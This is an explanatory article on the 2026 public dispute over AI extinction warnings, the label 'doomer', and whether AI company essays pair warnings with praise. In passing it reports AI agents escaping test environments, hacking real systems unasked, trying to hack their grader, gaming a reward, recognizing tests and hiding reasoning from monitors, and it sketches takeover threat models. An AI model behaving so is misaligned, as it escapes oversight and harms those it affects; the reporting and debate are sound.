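# Are AI Doom Warnings and Calls for a Slowdown Overstated? The "Doomer" Dispute

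## The dispute over AI warnings and the word "doomer"

The "doomer" dispute is a public argument over warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) may escape human control or kill everyone. "Doomer" is a mostly pejorative label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many of the warnings come from people who build AI. Critics say the warnings advertise the technology, help AI companies shape their own regulation, or draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Defenders say the people giving the warnings are trying to describe an uncertain danger honestly.

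### The week of 8 September 2026

Researchers had argued over AI warnings for years, largely among themselves, before one resignation brought the dispute to a mass audience. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking.) Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them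 but raced anyway because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly.

In one post in the thread, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he went on to say that executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press and express fear in private. He was accusing the companies of playing down a danger that critics suspect them of exaggerating. He called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed.

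Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied within an hour and a half. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. He also called the risk from existing models "low", a qualification that fewer people repeated. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how extinction would happen. Samuel Marks, who runs another Anthropic safety team and was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

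More insiders then spoke out, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine of them. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction but found the pace "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he and his colleagues were simply scared and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," which gave paddo (2026) the title *I Agree With Jacob*.

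Reactions split at once. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. The editors at Axios, who had talked with dozens of company insiders over several months, thought it "reckless not to take them seriously", though they conceded in the same newsletter that nobody could validate warnings this vague. Others jeered. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* recommended reading Coxon's best-known sentence aloud by a campfire, with a flashlight under the chin. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the resignation familiar and the replies from Anthropic's staff shocking. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do. Although Coxon had tried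 to head off the charge, critics said Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor them. They could point to the timing, since Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Nolan said could approach $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

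Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Coxon attributed the larger audience to timing. Huamani (2026) recalls in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that models had broken out of their testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Lichtenberg also cites the public's new hostility to data centers and the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim grows more plausible to people because they keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true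 claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

### What the warnings are about

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the feared routes to catastrophe roughly in two. People might use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make biological or chemical arms, or they might lose control of the AI itself. Coxon and Hubinger were talking mainly about loss of control, and that fear has two parts.

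One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. Developers train a model by reinforcing some behavior and discouraging other behavior, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and then test the result. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align a model, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Tests are less useful if the model can recognize them, which Coxon told Axios he encounters daily in his work. As a small-scale example of misalignment, Marks cited the summer's escapes, in which models from more than one developer hacked into real companies although nobody had asked them to.

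A break-in at a software company is a long way from extinction, and the step between them needs a further argument. The usual one runs as follows. More intelligent beings outcompete less intelligent ones. A system far more capable than people, with almost any goal its makers did not intend, would find it useful to gather resources and to avoid correction. Humanity would then lose, perhaps as a side effect. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, who does not accept this conclusion, lists the premises it relies on:

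- Superintelligence is possible, and practical to build.
- It would be more or less all-powerful from a human point of view.
- It would be unfriendly to humanity by default.
- People could align it, but only through a very difficult engineering program.
- Current methods of research and development can produce it.
- Today's chatbot-style systems are a major step on the way.

He rates them between "pretty likely but not proven" and "very unlikely but not disproven". The list is fair, and it shows where people stop agreeing. Someone can accept that superintelligence would be deadly but deny that current methods lead to it, or accept that it is coming but deny that it would be unfriendly.

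The other part of the fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, the successor does the same work better, and the interval between generations shrinks. Checking a model for misalignment still takes people time. If capability grows faster than the means of checking it, an error that developers would once have caught between generations may pass into the next, more powerful one. This is why Hubinger could call today's models low-risk and still give an alarming figure for the decade. Coxon likewise said on CNN that current abilities scared him less than the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent.

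Axios was nearly right to say that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat. One exception was Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, who said that week that he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A world in which everyone lives but machines permanently make all the important decisions would count. A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. The phrase started as shorthand on LessWrong, an internet forum, around 2009 and reached the newspapers in 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that it became a question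 for lawmakers and investors too in September 2026. People who quote a p(doom) often leave out the time span, the outcomes that count as doom, and whether the figure assumes that someone builds superintelligence.

Analysts usually quantify a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think this formula fits existential risk badly. Eight billion deaths at a probability of 5 percent come to 400 million expected deaths, but at one in a million they come to 8,000. The result depends heavily on the probability, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats even 5 percent as far more than enough reason to shut down the whole field. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil argue that nobody can prove or disprove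 such futures, and that people can only ask how plausible their assumptions are.

### Where "doomer" comes from

The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate. By 2008 journalists had found self-described doomers on internet forums about peak oil, the point after which oil production would decline for good. Members expected society to collapse, and some traded survival advice. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew a "Doomer" cartoon of a man in his twenties, dressed in dark clothes, who had given up. He was one of a family of mocking figures with names adapted from "boomer". Commentators then applied the word to climate change, especially after Jonathan Franzen's 2019 essay in *The New Yorker* argued against the hope of averting catastrophe. In most of these uses a doomer expects the worst and doubts that anyone can stop it.

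The word "doomer" became attached to AI around 2023, when the warnings first became front-page news. That year the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement, reprinted in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of others signed it. The statement gives no probability or mechanism and proposes no policy, so someone who puts the danger at 1 percent can sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 99 percent.

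Critics objected within days, and their objections were the same ones made in 2026. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and biased systems. The Columbia Journalism Review quoted her alongside others who thought the industry was making itself sound both all-powerful and responsible. In June, Fortune (2023) used the word "doomerism" in reporting the view of Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, that fears of extinction distracted people from the real risks.

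Most people called "doomers" did not choose the name. Landau-Taylor, who uses it and apologizes for being rude, writes that opponents coined it, that many of its targets find it somewhat offensive, and that some have adopted it because nothing better caught on. The same people first called their cause "AI safety", until others began to use that name for smaller worries such as chatbot bias. They switched to "AI alignment", but the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which failed because it is hard to pronounce.

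People with little else in common use the word "doomer" for quite different targets. An essay in Salon (2024), written from the left, applies it to two movements: rationalism, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking, and effective altruism, whose members try to do the most good with limited money and time. The essay charges that the doomers did more to start the AI race than anyone who wanted one. Landau-Taylor, whose politics differ from Salon's, makes the same charge against the same people. In September 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "doomer posting". According to Gizmodo, Amodei's long essays have also earned him the label. In July 2025 he went on a podcast to answer those who call him a doomer, and The Singju Post's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025) transcribes the interview. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*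 uses the word in a friendlier way, introducing a set of interviews with worried experts by calling it a weird time to be an AI doomer.

### One label for several opinions

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get someone called a doomer. The mildest, exemplified by the 2023 statement, is that extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. A much stronger view, held by Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) is above 95 percent, is that extinction is highly probable but still worth fighting. The third is that extinction is inevitable and not worth resisting. This is what "doomer" would suggest to someone who knew the word from climate debates, but the view is rare among people worried about AI.

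The guide also gives a finer scale from the researcher Rob Bensinger, who calls people "risk fractionalists" below 2 percent, "AGI-wary" from about 2 to 20, "AGI-alarmed" from 20 to 80 and "AGI-grim" above 80. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks.) Yudkowsky belongs in the last group. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" begins in the AGI-wary range and has no stated upper limit. At the low end, it implies a 90 percent chance that AI does not kill everyone within the decade, so he and Yudkowsky disagree about what will probably happen. They also disagree about what to do, since Yudkowsky wants development halted and Hubinger works for a developer. Using the same label for both men obscures these disagreements and makes it easier for critics to treat a rebuttal of Yudkowsky as an answer to Hubinger.

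A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *some reasons to not say doomer*, makes a related complaint from inside the field. Its author had assumed that the word meant a p(doom) of 80 percent or more, but asked around at a party and found that people defined it differently. The post's larger objection is that the label turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks extinction is likely on present evidence should be able to change their mind next month, and that is harder once they are known as a doomer. The post suggests "AI pessimist" when a short term is needed.

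In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) asks readers to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word in his own sense, to mean not only the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers false and self-fulfilling, but also thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices rose to the top through sensational social media posts. They used language from religion and science fiction, called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and helped cause a backlash that polarized the issue. Yet he also writes in the same passage that the world is "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, and a few months earlier he had put the chance that things go really badly at 25 percent. His complaint is about tone and evidence, so it is compatible with any p(doom), including his own.

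Coxon told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly" because serious leaders in the industry have said publicly that they see a potential for human extinction. He also told *Time* that the word "doomer" is "kind of insane", Gizmodo reported, again pointing to chief executives' public statements. This is a decent answer to anyone who uses the label to place him on a fringe, but it doesn't show that the chief executives are right.

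### The camps

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) drew a first map of the debate by comparing one manifesto-like text from each of three groups. They compared the texts on four points: the hoped-for future, the diagnosis of present society, the view of science and technology, and how much say people have over the outcome.

The text chosen to represent believers in existential risk was *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. MIRI warns that a misaligned superintelligence would disempower or wipe out humanity, and calls for an international "off switch" for development. The accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were represented by *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen. He argues that more technology can solve any material problem, and that regulators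 and people who worry about technology are the obstacle. Critical AI scholars, who study the harm that AI does now, were represented by the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022. DAIR wants communities to decide what researchers build, and considers refusing to build something a respectable result.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its particular remedy, which shuts out more gradual policy that adjusts to evidence. The finding fits MIRI and Andreessen well. It fits DAIR less well, and they acknowledge that DAIR explicitly rejects such determinism. They also call their map a snapshot, which is appropriate because it uses only one text per camp. The choice of MIRI matters most, because it makes Yudkowsky's near-certainty represent everyone who worries about extinction. The map has no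 place for Hubinger, for a company head who warns about AI while building it, or for people who doubt that AI will ever be so powerful.

A fuller list has five camps, though the boundaries between them are loose. Safety researchers work on misalignment or warn about it, some inside the companies, like Hubinger and Marks, and some outside, like MIRI's staff and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They disagree about how likely catastrophe is and whether it is ethical to work for a leading developer. Company leaders who warn, chiefly Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, share much of the researchers' diagnosis but build the technology anyway. Anthropic's people say they do so because someone less careful would otherwise get there first. Within days of agreeing with Coxon, Amodei had published a plan for "pacing", his term for slowing capability gains so that safety work keeps up. This camp draws most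 of the suspicion about motives because its members sell the technology they warn about. Gomez also runs an AI company but does not belong to this camp.

Accelerationists agree with safety researchers that AI will be enormously powerful, but they disagree about whether that is good. Critics who focus on AI's present harms tend to distrust both groups. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres trace the two outlooks to one family of ideologies, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. According to Prospect, these include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the concern for the very distant future. The review by Bareis and colleagues also belongs in this camp. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with thin support, much talk of machines as if they were people, and little about infrastructure or the power of the big technology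 companies. Their criticism of those papers deserves to be taken seriously, but they searched the databases in September 2024, before two years of rapid progress, and left out the blogs and books where, by their own account, most of the debate takes place.

Some sceptics think the danger is remote because AI systems are not very capable, or not on a path to becoming so. Landau-Taylor sees no particular reason to expect superintelligence soon and calls forecasts of its arrival groundless. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of five experts answered no. This position has become harder to hold since Landau-Taylor wrote in January 2025. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. A person can accept every new capability and still doubt that it leads to catastrophe, but that is a different argument from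 saying the capabilities are not coming.

Scholars sometimes disagree about which side a person is on. Oldenburg and Papyshev see Andreessen as the chief opponent of existential-risk thinking. Bareis and his co-authors see him as one of the men whose ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move that thinking into the center of American policy. Andreessen's manifesto supports Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading. The journalist Derek Thompson listed the debate's "teams" in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026) as doomers, accelerationists, skeptics and several kinds of bubble-watcher. He declined to join any of them because he thought none had all the good arguments.

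### Belief, accuracy and benefit

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether the people giving the warnings believe them, whether the warnings are accurate, and who benefits from them.

Even if Hubinger meant every word of his post, his figure could be far too high or too low, because sincerity does not make anyone a good forecaster. Anthropic could also gain from the post without his intending it, if investors concluded that a company whose staff fear its product must have a remarkable product. If he instead wrote the post to impress investors, his motive would not change the actual chance of extinction.

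People on both sides of the September argument treated an answer to one question as an answer to another. Critics who cited valuations inferred that the warnings were hype because companies benefited from them. The editors at Axios argued that readers should take the danger seriously because insiders sounded frightened and had seen models that the public had not. The editors' inference is better, since people with access to unreleased models may know something, but it depends on what those insiders saw, which they did not describe in their posts.

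David Krueger, a professor of machine learning who puts his own p(doom) at 75 percent, testified to Canadian members of parliament about the claim that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt. He called it "demonstrably false" because the concerns are decades older than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, but thought they were frightened all the same. The history he cites shows that the companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't establish whether a given executive shares it today or how likely extinction is.

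## How company essays combine praise with warning

When heads of AI companies write about catastrophe, they usually write about curing diseases too. Some critics favor the cushion reading, the claim that warnings in company texts serve to make praise of the technology sound responsible. An executive who announced that his product would end most disease within ten years would sound like a salesman. If he adds that it might also do terrible harm, he sounds sober, and readers may not question the claim about disease. A reviewer at Quartz came close to this view of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay of January 2026, and thought it read partly as "a positioning statement".

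A warning might make readers more willing to believe the praise, even if the author wrote it out of plain fear. Critics usually mean that the author included the warning for that purpose, which is much harder to show than the effect.

### Telling a cushion from a forecast

A competing explanation is that an author may expect both great benefit and great danger because both follow from the belief that AI will become extremely capable. A system able to design a drug can probably help to design a pathogen. Amodei has held both views for years. *Article analysis*, a short commentary on his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quotes his view that most people underestimate both the upside of AI and how bad the risks could be.

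An essay that combines praise with warning could come from an author who means the warning or from one who includes it only to sound responsible. The details help distinguish them. The second author would probably be specific in praise, admit "serious risks" only in general terms, and say little about failures at their own company. Above all, deleting the warning would leave every recommendation unchanged.

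An author who expects both benefits and dangers from AI would describe the dangers about as specifically as the benefits, and would sometimes write about one without the other. That author would also recommend measures that make sense only if the danger is real, including some that delay the benefits. These are only tendencies, because a shrewd author who doesn't expect both could imitate one who does.

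### The opening of "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The first three paragraphs of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) fit the cushion reading well, but the next three fit it badly.

He begins with the benefits, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, speed up economic growth, create a world of abundance and bring about a renaissance of democracy and freedom. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He ends the paragraph by placing AI in a long line of technological miracles, provided that people use it carefully, and this condition is the first hint of danger.

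The risks come second and get about half the space, roughly 65 words against 120. Amodei lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. He links each to a longer document but doesn't explain here how or when any of them would happen. He writes that the risks are serious because AI is such a powerful technology. A critic could cite that sentence as a clear example of a warning that also praises the technology, but someone who expected both the benefits and the harms would write the same thing.

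The third paragraph, the longest at about 135 words, is about Anthropic. Amodei says the company has sought a middle way between not building AI, which would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast. He says it has tried to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and has spent a substantial part of its effort studying the risks and telling the public about them, even when that brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. By this point he has presented the technology as miraculous and dangerous, and Anthropic as the sort of company that ought to have it. The warning here promotes the company more than the technology, because a careful builder is worth having only if carelessness would be disastrous.

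Amodei then writes that over the last few months he has become convinced that this approach is not enough. He argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, although "progress will still seem fast". He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it does more of the work of building its successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere. The second is the summer's incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

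Amodei concedes that the incident hurt nobody and cost little, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same misalignment. He thinks that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

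Unlike the list in his second paragraph, this warning includes a mechanism, a recent case, a period within which it could prove wrong, and an admission about his own company. An editor could cut the second paragraph without weakening his argument, but without the two reasons there would be no case for the three-step plan that follows. The plan begins with outside evaluators inside the companies and ends with international agreement.

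Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers could learn enough from today's models to justify the extra time.

If the essay is an argument for slowing down, Amodei may have put the praise first to make the warning easier to accept. Anyone who asks an industry to slow down must face the objection that people will die because of the delay, and he opens with about as strong an example as one could find, a father who died a few years too early. This lets him ask for delay without sounding like an enemy of technology. His complaint about accusations of "doomerism" suggests that he had this difficulty in mind. But we can't tell from the order alone whether he wrote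 the praise to protect the warning or the other way around.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) again starts with disease, this time through Amodei's early career as a biologist. He turns to risk by the third sentence and attributes both the benefits and the harms to AI's capture of the power of cognition. He argues that the size of the risk depends on choices and that the right ones can make it very small, rejecting the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

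Most of the rest of the opening is about Anthropic and what he calls the Race to the Top, in which one company's responsible practices push others to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which practice won them over, and says those firms then become much more interested in that practice. He also says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

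In this opening Amodei mentions no particular incident, and he presents the dangers mostly as depending on how carefully developers work. Sceptics will find it stronger evidence than the September essay for the view that he describes the danger to make Anthropic look necessary. However, he now asks for more. He later outlines legislation, including speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

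### Praise alone, and fear first

Amodei does not always combine praise with warning, which weakens the cushion reading. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. The essay covers biology, neuroscience, economic development, governance and human meaning, and the results it describes include cures for most diseases and longer lives. Amodei later described it as an essay about a civilization that had already dealt with the risks. He therefore made his largest promises in a text that mostly left danger in the background.

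A critic can reply that by 2024 Amodei no longer needed to include a warning, because he was already known for giving them. At least one reader responded this way. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* praises him as a respected scientist known until then for a cautious, even gloomy, outlook. It calls him "not a salesman like Sam Altman", while noting that Altman frequently makes similar predictions. This is a clear example of the effect that the cushion reading describes, in which a reader doubts a promise from one executive but believes it from another who is known for warning. However, the reviewer also cites Amodei's doctorate in biophysics, which may have contributed to that trust, and is only one enthusiastic reader.

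Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* reverses the order, opening with the warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" that its institutions may not be mature enough to handle. It covers the benefits in a few sentences that refer back to the 2024 essay. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the newer essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

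Amodei explains what he fears by reprinting his 2024 definition of powerful AI unchanged. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Quartz's reviewer counted twelve times in the essay. The definition would also suit an advertisement, and it first appeared in an essay about cures. Any sincere warning about very capable AI has to describe what the AI can do, so it will contain some of what the critics call praise. Counting the grand claims in a text therefore does not distinguish an honest author from a promoter.

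Sometimes a journalist supplies the praise. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), whose reporters had the January essay before publication, introduces Amodei as the architect of the "most powerful and popular AI system for global business" and, in the same sentence, reports his warning of civilization-level damage. Someone who read only that article would have seen the praise and the warning much more closely combined than they are in the essay.

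Careful readers of the essay came to opposite conclusions. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* acknowledged the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position but did not accept it. It described him as someone close to the technology who felt obliged to say what was coming and who admitted where he might be wrong. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, had reservations about the essay but found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and work. That consistency is slight evidence against the idea that he invents a danger for each occasion, though one would also expect it from a company that had found a message and stuck to it.

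The best case for the cushion reading may be *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech that Jack Clark, one of Amodei's co-founders, gave at a conference in Berkeley. He compared people facing AI to children who switch on the light and find a real creature where they had hoped for a pile of clothes. The speech moves from that fear to optimism and back to fear, but the optimism is hardly about benefits. Clark defines a technology optimist as someone who thinks that humans can build artificial general intelligence and that it might arrive soon, and he is sure that the technology will go "so, so far". His praise is almost the same statement as his warning, because both are claims that the product will be enormously powerful.

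Clark also praises a product while describing his fears. He says Anthropic's new Sonnet 4.5 model is "excellent at coding", then reports that it shows many more signs of recognizing that it is a tool, which he compares to the pile of clothes beginning to move. He tells his listeners that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is guaranteed to lose, so he treats doubt about the capability claim as a failure to take the danger seriously.

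OpenAI's main contribution, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), is structured differently. Posted two days before Coxon resigned, it recalls a night in 2023 when early results persuaded Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He says that he and a colleague spent the night wondering how to alert others, not thinking about products. New therapies, abundance and ChatGPT's health information appear only in one paragraph near the end, about a hundred words in an essay of well over two thousand. Even if the warning is meant to protect this praise, it is many times longer than the praise.

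Pachocki's second piece, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), contains very little praise of AI or warning about it, and opens with neither. He proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and publishes OpenAI's own figures. He grants that this shows competitors where the company stands, but thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that disadvantage.

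A suspicious reader could see OpenAI's figures as self-promotion, with safety as the excuse for publishing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, took them as further evidence that progress is accelerating, which is certainly good publicity. He also thanked OpenAI for giving up something of value and called on Anthropic to do the same, so the disclosure can be a sacrifice even if it flatters the company.

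### How specific the warnings are, and what they change

The length of a warning says little if the warning is vague. Pachocki's is the most technical of the set, and much of it concerns the shortcomings of OpenAI's own methods. Developers reward a model for following written principles, he explains, but the training can fail in situations it did not cover. In the Hugging Face incident the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking other limits. OpenAI's main way of checking for such failures is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki says that the company can rely on this less and less:

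- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, which the company often has to supervise, and supervision may teach a model what to hide.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- They can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki admits that OpenAI's method for inspecting its models is becoming less reliable, which sellers do not usually volunteer. The same essay is also competitive. He calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and mentions incidents involving "a non-OpenAI model".

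Clark is specific in places, as when he retells a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score. Instead of finishing the race, the boat repeatedly circled through a barrel that gave points, crashing into walls and catching fire, because that scored more. This is a good illustration of a system pursuing what its makers measured instead of what they wanted. Clark's description of AI as a mysterious creature is a much larger claim, however, and he supports it mostly with imagery and with his point that AI already writes parts of its successors.

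His speech is weakest in its recommendations. He wants insiders to listen to labor groups and religious leaders, and he wants the public to force companies to release data on jobs, mental health and misalignment. These requests are sensible, and disclosure might reveal a danger early. But most of them would be worth making even if AI were only a disruptive consumer product, and none would slow the development of the systems he is "deeply afraid" of.

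Amodei wrote about the risks both before and after the events of the summer. In January he said that nothing in his essay was meant to communicate certainty or even likelihood, and he asked for limited rules. He wrote that much stronger action would need better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed then. In September he said that the acceleration of research and the Hugging Face attacks had provided such evidence, and he asked for a slowdown. One would expect this sequence from someone whose warnings guide his proposals. He had stated his condition publicly eight months earlier, when he could not have known that a rival's agents would meet it. A critic can fairly answer that Amodei judges for himself when the condition has been met, and that his plan still lets Anthropic build.

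Pachocki's warning has more effect on his proposals than on OpenAI's research program. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He promises that OpenAI will hold off on further scaling when it needs to. But the company still aims its research at recursive self-improvement, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

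He also says that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defenses against other people's AI. This makes danger a reason to build the product, which helps a company more than a warning that only makes its praise sound responsible. The argument may still be correct, and it would be if capable attackers were going to emerge whatever OpenAI did.

### Experiments on admitting a drawback

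Psychologists and marketing researchers have long studied two-sided messages, which argue for something while admitting its drawbacks. The cushion reading rests on the assumption that these admissions make a message more persuasive. They sometimes do, but the effect is usually small.

O'Keefe (1999), in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, combined more than a hundred experimental comparisons. Messages that raised a drawback and rebutted it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of about 0.08, while messages that raised a drawback without rebutting it were slightly less persuasive, at about minus 0.05. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in how far people were persuaded. Advertising was a partial exception, because an unanswered admission made the advertiser more credible without making the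 advertisement less persuasive. People expect advertisements to be one-sided, so candor may surprise them.

Eisend (2006), in *Two-Sided Advertising*, pooled the advertising experiments and found results more encouraging to sellers. Admitting a drawback made the source more credible and, on average, improved attitudes to the brand. The benefit depended on, among other things, how much negative information the advertiser gave and how much it mattered to the buyer.

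*When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) found that a flaw helps to sell a product only when it is minor, it comes after the good points, and buyers are paying little attention. In one experiment, the flaw was that hiking boots came in only a few colors. In another, the seller admitted that a chocolate bar was slightly broken, which helped sales to students who were busy with an exam. The proposed explanation is that distracted buyers form a good impression first, and a trivial flaw then makes the strengths stand out. Attentive buyers count the flaw against the product.

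Amodei's September opening puts the good points before the drawbacks, the order that worked for the chocolate, but otherwise has little in common with those experiments. His reader has to follow a long argument, and the drawback is the loss of control over AI. None of the experiments tested a product that might cause human extinction, so the results for broken chocolate can't be extrapolated that far. Ein-Gar and her colleagues found that the flaw must be minor, which suggests that the effect would reverse well before that point.

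O'Keefe's distinction is more useful. Amodei's essays mostly raise a danger and then answer it, as when he writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. That form has the small average advantage in persuasion. But the pacing essay argues for slowing down, not for buying a product as an advertisement would, so the risks are its argument and the cures are the other side that a fair speaker acknowledges. The experiments might then explain why the praise makes his warning more persuasive, but they do not show that the warning sells AI.

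### Executives who soften their fears

In a post that paddo quotes, Coxon accused executives of playing down their fears in public "to sound sensible". If he is right, all of these essays understate their writers' fears.

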